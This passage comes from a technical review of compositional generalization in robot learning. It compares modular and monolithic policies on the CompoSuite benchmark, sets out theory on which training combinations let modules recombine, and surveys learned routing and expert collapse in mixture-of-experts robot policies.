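In the first version of the paper (2023), Hussing and colleagues reported less favorable numbers for modules. With expert data, modular Q-learning succeeded on 76% of unseen tasks and monolithic imitation on 73%. The gap grew to 11 points on medium data and 16 on medium-replay data, but it can't be attributed to modules alone because the two agents also used different learning methods. Modular Q-learning led monolithic Q-learning by 7 or 8 points on all three datasets. The first version had no modular imitation agent. It also describes a modular structure only for the policy, while the final version uses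 one for the networks that estimate returns as well.

The expert recordings may favor the modular agents for another reason. Hussing and colleagues needed a policy that succeeded on all 256 tasks, so they trained a modular one with the same design as the modular agents they later tested. Its modules had learned to work together in every combination, including those left out of the recordings used to train the new agents. The modular agents therefore imitate behavior that is known to split into the same parts as their own modules. Demonstrations by people, or by 256 unrelated policies, might not split as cleanly into those parts, but the paper does not test this.

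### Mixing good and bad recordings

In practice, an engineer may have good demonstrations for some tasks and poor ones for the rest. Hussing and colleagues imitated this by using expert data for 76 tasks and warmstart data for another 148, again leaving out 32. Each of the 16 elements appears equally often in the 76 expert tasks, so an agent that learned each element from the expert data could apply it to the other tasks.

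Monolithic imitation succeeded on 7% of the unseen tasks, compared with 21% when it learned from medium data, although the two training sets contain a similar number of successful attempts. Hussing and colleagues conclude that the monolithic agents learned something like an average of good and bad behavior. The modular agents did better in this test.

The first version of the test replaced the warmstart data with recordings of untrained policies. Modular Q-learning succeeded on 23% of the unseen tasks, compared with 13% for monolithic Q-learning and 6% for monolithic imitation. The modular agent also had some success on training tasks for which it had only recordings of an untrained policy. Those tasks were not strictly held out, but the agent must have taken the necessary skills from other tasks, which is also a form of recombination.

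### When an element appears in a single task

Random sampling of training tasks makes recombination easier for a modular agent because each module is trained with many others. CompoSuite also has a restricted setting, in which one element appears in only one training task. If that element is the IIWA arm, the agent trains on one IIWA task and 55 tasks with other arms, then has to solve the 63 remaining IIWA tasks. A laboratory would want a similar ability if it bought a new arm and had time to train it on only one task.

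Mendez and colleagues tried this with PPO, and Hussing and colleagues with imitation of expert data. The success rates on unseen tasks were:

| Element with one training task | Monolithic, PPO | Modular, PPO | Monolithic, imitation | Modular, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIWA arm | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Hollow box | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Wall before the object | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
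| Pick and place | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

All the imitation agents averaged at least 0.88 success in training, but a single task makes up less than 2% of that average. The restricted module was trained with only one module of each other type, so it may have learned one complete behavior instead of a reusable part.

With imitation, the modular agent did better than the monolithic one in all four cases. Modular Q-learning did best with the arm, with a success rate of 0.18, or about 11 of the 63 tasks (up from 0.04 in the first version of the paper). Modules can therefore be recombined to some extent even in this setting, as long as the agent doesn't have to discover the behavior for itself, but none of these rates would be good enough for a working robot.

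Mendez and colleagues picked elements that single-task agents had learned relatively easily, so task difficulty alone does not explain the low scores. They also chose the wall rather than the empty scene because a policy that can get around any obstacle can trivially manage without one.

### Newer results on the same benchmark

CompoSuite tested random training sets of 56 and 224 tasks but no sizes in between. *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* covers part of this range with a different method. It trains a network on recordings of known tasks, uses the network to generate artificial recordings of an unseen task, and then trains a policy on these. With a monolithic generator and the largest training sets, the policies' returns were on average within 15% of those of policies trained on real recordings. Results were still good with 98 training tasks but much worse with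 56. Monolithic networks therefore also do poorly when trained on too few combinations.

The same paper tests a harder case, training on only 14 of the 64 IIWA tasks and testing on 32 others. Only two training tasks include the dumbbell, and none involves pushing a plate, which three test tasks require. The usual chain of modules had some success on the unseen tasks, but a policy that learned how to connect its parts succeeded almost twice as often. After four rounds of generating data and retraining, the average success rate reached 55%.

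That figure is not strictly a zero-shot result, because the method tests its policies on the unseen tasks, for about 20,000 time steps per task, to decide which artificial recordings to keep. The average also uses the best policy found for each task. Still, ordinary reinforcement learning that started from the same 14 expert datasets and trained directly on each unseen task for 100,000 steps almost never succeeded.

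*A Large Recurrent Action Model* (2024) also uses the recordings, but keeps one pair of elements from appearing together in training. It trains on 240 tasks and holds out the 16 that combine the Panda arm with the wall in front of the object. Each element still appears in 48 training tasks. In a random split, nearly every pair appears somewhere in training, so success rates from the two kinds of split are not comparable, even if both are reported as CompoSuite results.

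### Conditions behind the scores

All these results come from simulation, and the agents receive exact positions instead of camera images. CompoSuite can supply images, but its published comparison doesn't use them.

The task descriptor is just as important, because the wall and the doorway stand in the same place and have identical position readings. Without a descriptor, the agent cannot distinguish them until it has moved around and perhaps hit something. Mendez and colleagues propose a version of the benchmark without descriptors, in which an agent would identify the elements through a small amount of practice, but all their reported tests of unseen tasks supply the descriptor.

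The CompoSuite comparison also depends on one learning algorithm, PPO. Mendez and colleagues tuned it for the single-task agents and kept those settings for the other two types of agent, though the settings may not suit both equally well. They also had to modify PPO, because agents trained with the original version learned to vary only the movements that didn't affect the task and so stopped exploring too early. The offline experiments show that modules can also help with other algorithms, but results still depend strongly on which algorithm is used. Conservative Q-learning, another offline method, had no success on any task in Hussing and colleagues' experiments, even when it had expert data and was tested on its training tasks.

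Each average comes from three training runs, which is enough to establish large differences, such as 0.88 against 0.41, but not small ones. The monolithic PPO agent's score of 0.09 in the hollow box test has a standard error of 0.12, and modular imitation's score of 0.11 with the IIWA arm has a standard deviation of 0.11. Hussing and colleagues also ran only one attempt per task in each evaluation.

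A success rate on unseen tasks also doesn't distinguish between an agent that lacks a necessary skill and one that has the skill but fails to combine it with others. *ATOM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on real robots, is designed to separate these two kinds of failure. It measures how much of each basic task a policy completes and averages these scores over the skills that a combined task needs. It then estimates how much of the failure on the combined task is not due to weak basic skills. Each task gets only ten physical trials, but a comparable measure would have helped to interpret the monolithic agent's 0.41 in CompoSuite.

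Recent tests also make it harder to succeed by exploiting regularities in the training set. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) fine-tunes vision-language-action models, large pretrained networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot actions. In one of its simulated benchmarks, the robot has to put one of four colored cubes on one of four colored plates. The demonstrations cover only the four pairs of matching color, and the test uses the other 12. A policy that ignores which plate the instruction names and always chooses the one matching the cube would do perfectly in training but fail every test task.

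## Which combinations must training cover, and which tasks can be split at all?

A training set of 56 tasks may seem generous for CompoSuite's 16 elements, but it looks thinner once one counts how often particular elements occur together. A quarter of all tasks contain the plate, one in 16 contains the plate and the Panda arm, and one in 64 contains the plate, the Panda and the wall in front of the object. Random training sets therefore have these averages:

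| | 56 training tasks | 224 training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that contain a given element | 14 | 56 |
| Tasks that contain a given pair | 3.5 | 14 |
| Tasks that contain a given triple | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| Training tasks that differ from a held-out task in one element (of 12) | 2.6 | 10.5 |

With 56 training tasks, about 37% of all triples never occur. This matters because the obstacle, object and objective modules all shape the vector that the robot module receives. In almost half of the held-out tasks, those three modules never ran together in training, with any arm. With 224 training tasks, this happens in about one held-out task in 600.

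The counts help explain why the modular agent did so much better on unseen tasks with the larger training set, although the extra practice may also have contributed. But they don't explain why its success varied widely across the four smaller CompoSuite tests that kept one element constant, because the counts were the same in all four, with each pair of the other elements appearing in about two training tasks.

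### Connected and disconnected grids

It also matters which combinations training covers. Suppose that a policy has to output a single number, which is the sum of one number for the arm and one for the object. The true numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the arms and 10, 20, 30 and 40 for the objects, but the learner receives only the sums for the training tasks. Here it trains on seven of the 16 combinations:

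| | Box | Dumbbell | Plate | Hollow box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIWA | 11 | 21 | | |
| Jaco | | 22 | 32 | |
| Panda | | | 33 | 43 |
| Gen3 | | | | 44 |

These seven sums determine all the empty cells. To find the value for the IIWA and the hollow box, the learner can start from the 21 for the IIWA and the dumbbell. The Jaco's row shows that replacing the dumbbell with the plate adds 10, and the Panda's row shows that replacing the plate with the hollow box adds another 10, which gives 41. This works because the coverage is connected, meaning that one can get from any filled cell to any other by moving along rows and columns and turning only at filled cells.

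The next grid has eight filled cells, one more than the first, but they form two separate blocks:

| | Box | Dumbbell | Plate | Hollow box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIWA | 11 | 21 | | |
| Jaco | 12 | 22 | | |
| Panda | | | 33 | 43 |
| Gen3 | | | 34 | 44 |

A learner could assign 6 and 7 to the IIWA and the Jaco, and 5 and 15 to the box and the dumbbell. All eight training sums would still be right, but the IIWA and the hollow box would give 46 instead of 41, and the Panda and the box would give 8 instead of 13. Any other shift would fit the training data equally well, so the data don't determine any of the eight empty cells. One more training task, such as the Jaco with the plate, would determine all of them.

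Even in the connected grid, the learner could add 5 to every arm and subtract 5 from every object. These changes cancel out because every task has exactly one arm and one object. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes a similar ambiguity in trained networks, whose modules process two inputs separately before the network combines the results. The modules learned the correct functions apart from an added constant and a scaling factor, which was enough for the network to handle new combinations.

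### When a student recovers the teacher's modules

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, proved a version of this result for neural networks. In their setting, a student network learns to copy the outputs of a teacher network. Each of the teacher's modules is a set of weights, and a task mixes a few of them into the weights of one hidden layer:

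W = z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + … + z_MΘ_M

Θ₁ to Θ_M are the M modules, and the numbers z₁ to z_M state how strongly the task uses each one. Most of them are zero. The student has the same structure but does not receive these numbers, so it has to infer its own from examples of each task. Three conditions are central to the proof:

- Every module occurs in at least one training task.
- The training tasks are connected, meaning that a series of tasks, each sharing a module with the next, links any two of them.
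- The student has exactly as many modules and hidden units as the teacher.

If the student then fits the training tasks perfectly, it can fit every other mixture of the teacher's modules. Its own modules are linear combinations of the teacher's. The number of training tasks required grows only linearly with the number of modules, although the number of possible combinations grows exponentially.

Schug and colleagues illustrate connectedness with six modules and tasks that each use two. Training on the pairs (1, 2), (2, 3), (4, 5) and (5, 6) includes every module, but the student may still fail on tasks that combine 1 and 6. Adding tasks that combine 3 and 4 connects the two groups. According to the theorem, three randomly drawn tasks from each of these five pairs, 15 in all, are then enough.

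Without the link, a student can fail just because it has learned a module with the neurons in a different order. Suppose the hidden layer has two neurons, each neuron replaces negative values with zero, and the output is the sum of the two. For some input, the teacher's module 1 contributes 3 to the first neuron and −3 to the second, while its module 2 contributes 2 and −2. Module 1 alone gives an output of 3, and module 2 alone gives 2. A student that has learned module 2 in reverse order, as −2 and 2, gets the same outputs on both tasks. When a task combines the modules, however, the teacher's neurons receive 5 and −5 and its output is 5, while the student's neurons receive 1 and −1 and its output is 1.

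No learning method can get around this kind of gap. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, point out that if coverage is disconnected, two different teachers can produce identical training data, so even a perfect fit to the data doesn't identify which teacher produced it.

The theorem has limits as a guide to robot policies. It assumes unlimited examples of each training task, inputs from the entire input space, and strengths that vary continuously within each combination. Its modules merge into one layer rather than forming a chain. The student also needs examples of a new task to infer the strengths, so the result is not zero-shot. Finally, the theorem describes a student that already fits its training tasks perfectly, and Schug and colleagues can't guarantee that gradient descent will find such a solution.

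Schug and colleagues' experiments relax some of these assumptions. In one, an agent moves around a grid and collects colored objects, and each task combines up to three of eight sets of color preferences. The network learns to predict the returns of different actions. When the researchers divided the preferences into groups that never mixed in training, the modular networks' errors on new combinations rose noticeably, although the number of training combinations was comparable. In another grid world, each goal combines a maze, a target object, an action and a quadrant. Modular networks predicted the best actions for new goals more accurately than two monolithic designs did.

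### Isolated steps and compound tasks

Coverage is most disconnected when each training task uses only one module. Schug and colleagues also tested this case, and their modular networks did poorly on tasks that combined modules, even though training had included every module.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports a similar result for language models. It treats a written chain of reasoning as a combination of two kinds of module: skills, which carry out single operations, and routing mechanisms, which select intermediate results and pass them on. In controlled experiments, models trained on compound traces, which contain several modules, generalized better than models trained on the modules in isolation. The most effective procedure in the study starts with supervised training on compound traces that cover every module, then uses reinforcement learning focused on combinations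 absent from those traces.

Isolated exercises are at a disadvantage because they give a model no examples of passing a result from one operation to the next. Similarly, a robot's object module gets no practice at passing its output to a robot module if it never runs with one. But language models reason step by step in text, whereas the modules of a robot policy exchange vectors at every time step, so the finding is only indirect evidence about robots.

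### The harm from spare capacity

The condition on the student's size addresses the same problem as Devin and colleagues' warning about "receptors". A network with spare neurons can reserve some of them for particular training combinations. Schug and colleagues construct an example in which the teacher has one hidden neuron and three modules, A, B and C. Training covers A with B and B with C, so it is connected. The student has three neurons:

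| Student's neuron | Modules it responds to | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|
| First | A and B | added |
| Second | B and C | added |
| Third | B | subtracted |

When a task uses A and B, the first neuron gives the right answer, and the second and third both receive only B's contribution and cancel out. When a task uses B and C, the second neuron gives the right answer, and the first and third cancel out. But the student can be wrong when a task uses all three modules. If they contribute 3, −2 and 3 for some input, the teacher's neuron receives 4 and outputs 4. The student's first two neurons each receive 1 and its third receives −2, which becomes zero, so the student outputs 2.

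In experiments, giving the student slightly more capacity than the teacher helped because it made the student easier to train. When modules were either on or off, the student recovered them noticeably less well once it had more than eight times the teacher's hidden units or more than twice its modules. Larger students caused no apparent problem when module strengths varied continuously.

Redhardt and colleagues got a more favorable result with large networks. They trained ordinary networks, without separate modules, on a similar family of tasks that each combined up to three of 16 modules, and gave the networks a description of each task. With enough training tasks, larger networks consistently did better on unseen combinations. The best networks accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the correct outputs with each of the six types of task description tested, which included language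 and a set of examples.

The two findings are compatible, because a large network that can memorize its training combinations need not do so. Redhardt and colleagues proved that the number of neurons needed to solve all combinations grows only linearly with the number of modules, while the number needed to memorize them all grows exponentially. They suggest that training tends to favor the simpler solution, but they have no proof that training will find it. Memorizing a small grid takes few neurons, so the risk of receptors is probably greater there.

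They also varied how often each module appeared. Making a few modules rare noticeably lowered performance, while making a few very common did no harm. This fits the poor results in CompoSuite's restricted setting, where one element occurs in only one training task. Coverage there will normally still be connected, because that task shares its other three elements with other training tasks. The agents perhaps did poorly because a network can easily memorize a single task.

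### Training has to reveal what each part does

Training can include an element without teaching its module everything it needs. For example, if the plate appears only in push tasks, the plate module never has to grip a plate, so it can't be expected to work in a shelf task.

In *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) turn this idea into a condition on the training data. They study images of two simple shapes, where one can cover part of the other. A separate function draws each component (one of the two shapes) from its position, size, shape and color, and a fixed rule combines the two drawings. Training must include every value of each component, and must pair each value with enough values of the other component to reveal its full effect on the output. If the front shape always hides the same corner of the back shape in training,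 for example, the data never shows what that corner looks like.

Wiedemer and colleagues prove that a model satisfying these conditions and matching the training data perfectly will also be right on all new combinations. The proof also requires some technical conditions and that the model already have the correct rule for combining the parts. In a modular policy, the designer fixes the order of the modules, but training has to determine how the robot module uses the vector it receives. The policy therefore has to learn part of the combining rule that they assume is known.

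Their experiments measure R², which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and negative if the reconstruction is worse than always predicting the average image. In most experiments, one shape stayed in or near a standard form while the other varied. In the grid of arms and objects, this corresponds to training every arm with one object and every object with one arm.

| Model | Training data | R² on familiar combinations | R² on all combinations |
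|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | Random combinations | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| Monolithic | One shape varies at a time | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| Compositional | One shape varies at a time | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Compositional | The same, with some values missing | 0.954 | 0.895 |
| Compositional | The two shapes always similar | 0.867 | 0.589 |

The first row shows that the monolithic network could represent all the images, but when training covered only a small part of the grid, nothing led it to the right solution. The compositional model had the right structure built in and did well. When values were missing from training, its errors appeared exactly in the region left out. In the last row, the two shapes overlapped so heavily in every training image that parts of the back shape were never visible.

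The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. One version of the model drew partly transparent shapes, which violates the second condition, but it still reached 0.979 on all combinations.

### Does the architecture match the data?

Even with good coverage, training may not lead modules to divide the work as the designer intended. Jarvis and colleagues studied this problem in linear modules trained on a small family of datasets with known structure. They conclude that modular architectures are necessary for systematic generalization in this setting, but that modules specialize only when their division of the inputs and outputs matches the structure of the data. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* adds that the data must have such a structure to begin with, since the parts of its network specialized only when features of the environment were meaningfully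 separable.

Ordinary networks succeeded in Redhardt and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that large nonlinear networks do not need modules if they have enough training tasks. Separable data is harder to do without, because no architecture can recombine factors whose effects change with every combination.

### A shelf that suits one arm

In the grids of sums, the effect of changing the object was the same for every arm. Robot tasks often violate this. Suppose that a long arm and a short arm each have to put a plate on a low shelf and on a high one. The numbers in this invented example are the best angles for the gripper, in degrees below the horizontal:

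| | Low shelf | High shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Long arm | 50 | 30 |
| Short arm | 40 | −40 |

For the long arm, raising the shelf lowers the best angle by 20 degrees. If training leaves out the short arm with the high shelf, a learner that adds up separate effects will start from the short arm's 40 degrees with the low shelf, subtract 20, and predict 20 degrees. The right answer is −40 degrees, because the high shelf is near the limit of the short arm's reach and the gripper has to come up from below. The prediction is wrong by 60 degrees even though the coverage is connected and the learner fits all three training tasks.

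Training on the fourth task doesn't solve the problem if the policy can only add a number from the arm module to a number from the shelf module. No choice of numbers is right for all four tasks, and the best compromise is wrong by 15 degrees in each. An arm module with several layers could learn to respond differently to the high shelf, but only by training on the fourth task, which would then no longer be held out.

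In statistics, this is called an interaction between factors. The more factors interact, the more combinations training must cover. If every CompoSuite task had one correct number as its answer, a learner that treated the elements as unrelated labels would need at least this many training tasks to work out the rest:

| The answer depends on | Training tasks needed |
|---|---|
| Separate effects of the elements | 13 |
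| Also on interactions between pairs | 67 |
| Also on interactions among triples | 175 |
| Also on interactions among all four | 256 |

The first figure is the number of elements, 16, minus the three shifts that make no difference, such as adding 5 to every arm and subtracting 5 from every object. In the last row, recombination is impossible because every task is a special case.

A training set of 56 tasks is therefore large enough if the elements have separate effects, but too small if every pair can interact. A set of 224 could also cover interactions among triples. Real policies don't fit this model exactly, because a network also receives positions and joint angles and can exploit similarities between elements. Still, interactions between pairs would help explain why 56 training tasks were too few in CompoSuite, while 98 gave good results in *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for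 Robot Control*.

### Separating the world from the task

Whether factors interact depends partly on where the designer divides the policy. In the shelf example, they interact because the shelf module affects the gripper's angle, which depends on the arm's reach. If the module passed on only the shelf's position, a controller with a model of each arm could calculate a suitable angle.

*World-Task Factorization for Robot Learning* (Sebastián, Pfisterer et al., 2026) argues that this kind of division should come before any other. World factors, such as an arm's geometry, its sensors and the obstacles around it, exist whatever the robot is trying to do. Task factors include which goal comes first and when a short-term setback is worth accepting. In the paper's system, people specify the world factors as equations, and only the task factors are learned.

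They support this with an argument from Bayesian model comparison, which favors models that fit the data well without allowing for many possibilities that never occur. Their comparison with an end-to-end network, which learns everything from data, comes down to two terms:

log (V_network / (V_world · V_task)) + (difference in best fit)

Each V measures the range of parameter settings that a model allows before it has any data. If this range is a million times larger for the end-to-end network, the first term is about 14, using natural logarithms. The network must then fit the data better by more than 14 units of log-likelihood to be preferred. If the equations are known, there is little to learn about the world, so V_world is close to 1.

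The argument assumes that world factors stay the same when the task changes and that people can write them down accurately. If the equations for friction or a soft object are wrong, the second term can outweigh the first. Sebastián and colleagues also let the task factors depend on the world factors, so the division doesn't remove every interaction. A trade-off between speed and safety that works for the long arm could still be wrong for the short one.

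The two parts meet through gradients, which show how a small change in an action would change the cost. For the plate and the shelf, with x as the plate's position, the chain rule gives:

∂cost/∂action = ∂cost/∂x · ∂x/∂action

The first factor on the right belongs to the task and is the same for both arms when the plate is in the same place. The second comes from the equations for the particular arm. The same task can therefore produce different joint movements for each arm, without any training on that pair of arm and shelf. Following the steepest gradient can be shortsighted, for instance when an obstacle is in the way, so Sebastián and colleagues train a small policy that weighs the available gradients against each other and can redirect the resulting movement.

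The tests covered a search by a flying and a ground robot, a handover between two arms, and puzzles with pressure plates. The system outperformed end-to-end learned policies in all three, and did at least as well as hand-designed controllers. Without retraining, it also handled larger teams and new obstacles, and worked on real robots. These tests mostly change the environment around a learned task, which is where the method should have the greatest advantage.

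In *Building Generalization Into Behavior Generation Via Adaptive Compositions of Regularities*, Battaje, Bernhard and colleagues (2026) raise another objection to fixed chains of modules: the relationships that matter can change from moment to moment. An obstacle near the robot's path may determine the whole movement but have no effect when it is off to the side. Like Sebastián and colleagues, they build on the AICON framework, in which the influence of each physical relationship depends on how informative it currently is.

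Their simulated robot had to keep a fixed distance from a target using a visual sensor that didn't measure distance directly. The designers gave it four relationships, such as the fact that nearby objects shift more in view than distant ones when the robot moves sideways. It behaved appropriately in 16 of 17 scenarios that they had not considered during design, including moving targets, obstacles and changes to its sensors. In the other scenario, the robot controlled its acceleration but couldn't measure its velocity, and the four relationships provably did not contain enough information to infer its velocity.

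## Can the connections between modules be learned?

In most of the modular policies described so far, a person decided how the modules connect, and a task descriptor selected the module for each position. Without that help, an agent has to learn both what each module should do and how to combine the modules. The review *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls this a "chicken and egg" problem. When a module changes, the best way to combine the modules may change too, and new combinations change what each module has to learn.

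Researchers have tried to learn the connections between modules by searching through all combinations, training a second network to weight the modules, and using attention to determine which parts exchange information.

### Trying every combination

Mendez and colleagues deal with the problem by never changing the modules and their connections at the same time. Their lifelong learner has four modules in each layer and meets tasks one after another:

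1. Initialization: each of the first four tasks trains its own chain of modules, with nothing shared.
2. Selection: for each later task, the agent freezes all modules, assembles every possible chain and runs each one for ten episodes. It picks the chain with the highest average return.
3. Exploration: the agent copies the modules in that chain and trains the copies on the new task with PPO.
4. Consolidation: the agent updates the original modules using recorded data, with no further practice.

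Keeping the modules frozen during selection favors a chain that already nearly works, so the original modules need little change later. Exploring with copies prevents changes to the originals early in training, when most of what the agent learns about a task is wrong.

Consolidation uses 100,000 recorded time steps per task, from the new task and from earlier ones that share its modules. An agent that learns only from recordings can overestimate the value of actions that never occur in them, and it can't correct the mistake by trying those actions. Mendez and colleagues therefore use batch-constrained Q-learning, which trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions and restricts the critic to actions that are likely in the recordings.

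They first tested the learner on 64 grid-world tasks, one for each combination of four target colors, four kinds of static object and four versions of the controls. In one version, for example, the command to turn right moves the agent forward. On average, the learner mastered new tasks faster than agents trained separately on each task, and it did not forget earlier ones. It had 86,350 trainable weights, 8% of the 1,080,320 in the separate networks.

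The version that had to search for its modules also beat three monolithic lifelong learners that received full task descriptors. Two of those did much worse than training on each task separately, and the third learned quickly but forgot earlier tasks. The modular architecture explains only part of this advantage. When Mendez and colleagues gave the same architecture to one of the rival methods, it improved but still performed much worse than their own, so the separate stages matter too.

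The search still worked when the first four tasks had elements in common, and the number of modules per layer made little difference. As the agent completed more tasks, newly assembled chains performed better before any training on the new task. However, this was zero-shot performance only for a version of the learner that was told which modules to use.

### Why zero-shot transfer suffered on robots

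On 48 simulated robot tasks, the modular learners again learned fastest and used 16% as many weights as separate networks. But consolidation lowered their success on the task they had just learned, and training on later tasks only partly restored it.

The robot agents also tended to stop exploring too early when they started from existing modules. Mendez and colleagues made three changes to the training procedure:

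- If the assembled policy had no success at first, they multiplied the weights of its output layers by 0.01, which removed most of its existing tendency towards particular movements.
- They limited the size of the mean commands.
- They fixed the amount of random variation in the commands, which the policy would normally learn.

These changes made it possible to learn all the tasks but often prevented zero-shot transfer. Mendez and colleagues do not test which change was responsible. The first is unlikely to be the cause, since it applies only to policies that were already failing. The fixed variation is more plausible. Its standard deviation for the joints was 1, equal to the largest mean command the policy could give, and the agent also sampled its commands during tests. A chain that would have worked with precise commands could fail with that much noise.

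### What the search costs

With three layers of four modules, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 chains to try, which takes 640 episodes. A grid-world episode lasts at most 64 steps, so the search uses at most 40,960 of the million steps of practice on each task, or about 4%.

The number of steps a search takes grows as fast as the number of tasks. Searching CompoSuite's 256 combinations would take 2,560 episodes of 500 steps, or 1.28 million steps. With eight elements per factor, there would be 4,096 combinations and the search would take about 20 million steps, twice as many as CompoSuite's agents were given to learn each task. Mendez and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that larger problems would need shortcuts.

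The search also depends on at least one chain earning some reward. In the grid world, nearly all the reward comes from reaching the target. If no chain reaches it in ten episodes, the agent has almost no basis for choosing one.

### Weighting the modules

A router avoids the search by calculating how much to use each module. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Soft Modularization*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2020) arrange modules in layers and connect every module to every module in the next layer. A second network, the router, takes the task identifier and the current state and outputs a weight for each connection. The input to module i in the next layer is then:

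inputᵢ = p₁ × (output of module 1) + p₂ × (output of module 2) + …

The weights p₁, p₂, … come from a softmax function. If two modules output 4 and 10 and have weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the next module receives 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 10 = 5.5. A small change in the weights changes this number slightly, so gradient descent can train the router together with the modules. A hard router, which picks one module per layer, has no such gradient and must learn its choices by trial and error while the policy is learning the same way.

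Yang and colleagues tested this on Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 simulated tasks for a single robot arm, such as opening a drawer or closing a door. These are the average success rates when goal positions vary:

| Method | 10 tasks | 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One network with a separate output layer per task | 67.4% | 34.2% |
| Mixture of four complete policies | 40.0% | 37.5% |
| Hard routing | 27.0% | 29.1% |
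| Soft modularization, two layers of two modules | 71.8% | 60.4% |
| Soft modularization, four layers of four modules | 68.4% | 61.0% |

The router also gave similar weights to similar tasks, such as opening and closing a drawer. This suggests that the tasks shared parts of the network, although nobody had specified which parts to share.

Later results cast doubt on whether the routing was responsible. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) widened a plain network until it had about as many weights as each specialized design. The plain network matched or beat all of them, including soft modularization. Yang and colleagues had instead found that soft modularization succeeded 60% of the time on 50 tasks with fixed goals, compared with 50% for a plain network with 4.2 times as many weights.

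The two comparisons used different reward functions, and only Yang and colleagues adjusted how much each task counted in training. Their success rate dropped considerably without this adjustment, which McLean and colleagues left out to isolate the effect of the architecture. In *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025), changing only the reward functions from the original to newer ones raised soft modularization's success rate on the 10 tasks from 71.4% to 84.9%.

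None of these results measure recombination, because the agents were tested on the tasks they had trained on. Soft modularization in this form is also unlikely to solve an unseen task zero-shot. Its task identifier has one entry per task, so a new task would need an input that the router was not trained on. A descriptor that lists a task's elements would avoid this problem, but Yang and colleagues left zero-shot use to future work.

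### When a few modules do all the work

A router can also fail to use the modules it has. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) studied this on artificial data for which the right division of work is known. In the simplest case, each example contains two numbers and a label for the rule that applies. Each rule is a different weighted sum of the two numbers. The network has one module per rule, so ideally each module would learn one rule.

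Collapse means that the network leaves some modules largely unused. One of their measures looks at the least used module:

collapse = 1 − (number of modules) × (share of the least used module)

When four modules are used equally, the smallest share is 0.25 and collapse is 0. If one module is never used, collapse is 1, and another module has to cover at least two rules.

Modules can be used equally without specializing. A router that picks modules at random avoids collapse, but every module works on every rule. Mittal and colleagues therefore also measured how far the routing was from a one-to-one match between modules and rules.

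They trained about 20,000 models with between 2 and 32 rules, and compared four designs:

- a monolithic network
- modules with routing learned from the whole input
- modules with routing learned from the rule label alone
- modules with the correct routing supplied

The networks with the correct routing usually performed best, especially when there were many rules. Learned routing beat the monolithic network, but often only slightly. Both kinds of learned routing suffered from collapse and poor specialization, which got worse as the number of rules grew. Routing from the label alone helped only somewhat, even though the label contained everything the router needed.

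Gradient descent therefore failed to find a division of work that the network could represent and that would have improved its performance. These experiments used unlimited artificial data and no robots. They tested larger input values and sequences of different lengths, but not new combinations of rules. They show that learned routing can fail even before modules are recombined.

### Collapse in robot policies

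Recent robotics papers describe the same problem in mixtures of experts, networks in which a router sends each input to a few of many subnetworks. *LAR-MoE* (2026) attributes it to a feedback loop. When the router selects an expert often, that expert receives more gradient updates and improves faster, so the router selects it even more often. The remaining experts get little training.

*VER* (2025), which selects among vision experts for robot tasks, found that the router can settle on an arbitrary set of experts very early in training. The policy that uses the experts' output is still random at that point, so the router has no good basis for preferring any of them, and its choice depends on the random seed. Experts outside this set then receive only weak, indirect updates, and the router may never select them again.

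The proposed remedies act at different points in this loop. *VER* lets the router use many combinations of experts at first and restricts it to a few later, which made the results more consistent across seeds. *LAR-MoE* trains the router before the experts. *Learning Multi-Modal Trajectory Policies for Data-Efficient Robotic Manipulation* (2026) adds random noise to the router's scores and divides them by a learned number, the temperature. If two experts score 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives them 73% and 27% of the weight, while a temperature of 2 gives them 62% and 38%.

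A more common remedy is a penalty for using experts unequally. *CoRDE* (2026) objects that physical tasks naturally require some skills more often than others, so forcing equal use distorts the division of work. If a robot spends most of its time reaching and very little turning knobs, an expert for knobs should be used rarely.

*Semantically Structured Mixture-of-Experts for Compositional Robotic Manipulation* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that using experts equally can split a single skill, such as grasping, across several of them. This may harm recombination as much as collapse does, because an expert that has learned to grasp in only some tasks may be unable to grasp in a new one.

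Their solution brings back some human knowledge in the form of language. Before training, a vision-language model divides each demonstration into skills described by a verb and a noun, such as "pick up, red cup". A small network learns to predict the next skill from the camera images and the instruction, and the router uses this prediction to choose experts. An extra training objective encourages the router to choose overlapping sets of experts for similar skills.

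Deng and colleagues report better results than other mixtures of experts on several multi-task benchmarks. To learn a new task, they freeze the experts and retrain only the skill predictor and the router. Mendez and colleagues' selection stage also keeps the modules fixed while learning how to combine them, but it uses exhaustive search instead of gradient descent. Deng and colleagues' method still needs data from the new task, so it isn't zero-shot transfer either.

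### Attention between factors

In *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control*, Pham, Hussing and colleagues keep the task descriptor but let the network learn how the modules connect. The descriptor selects one encoder per element, for example the plate encoder instead of the box encoder. Each encoder turns its part of the state into a vector. Self-attention then lets every vector draw on all the others, and training determines how strongly, whereas the hand-designed chain would pass the vectors along in a fixed order. The policy averages the results and turns the average into an action.

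This policy succeeded almost twice as often as the chain when both trained on expert recordings of 14 tasks with the IIWA arm. It was slightly smaller, with about 106,000 weights compared with the chain's 108,000.

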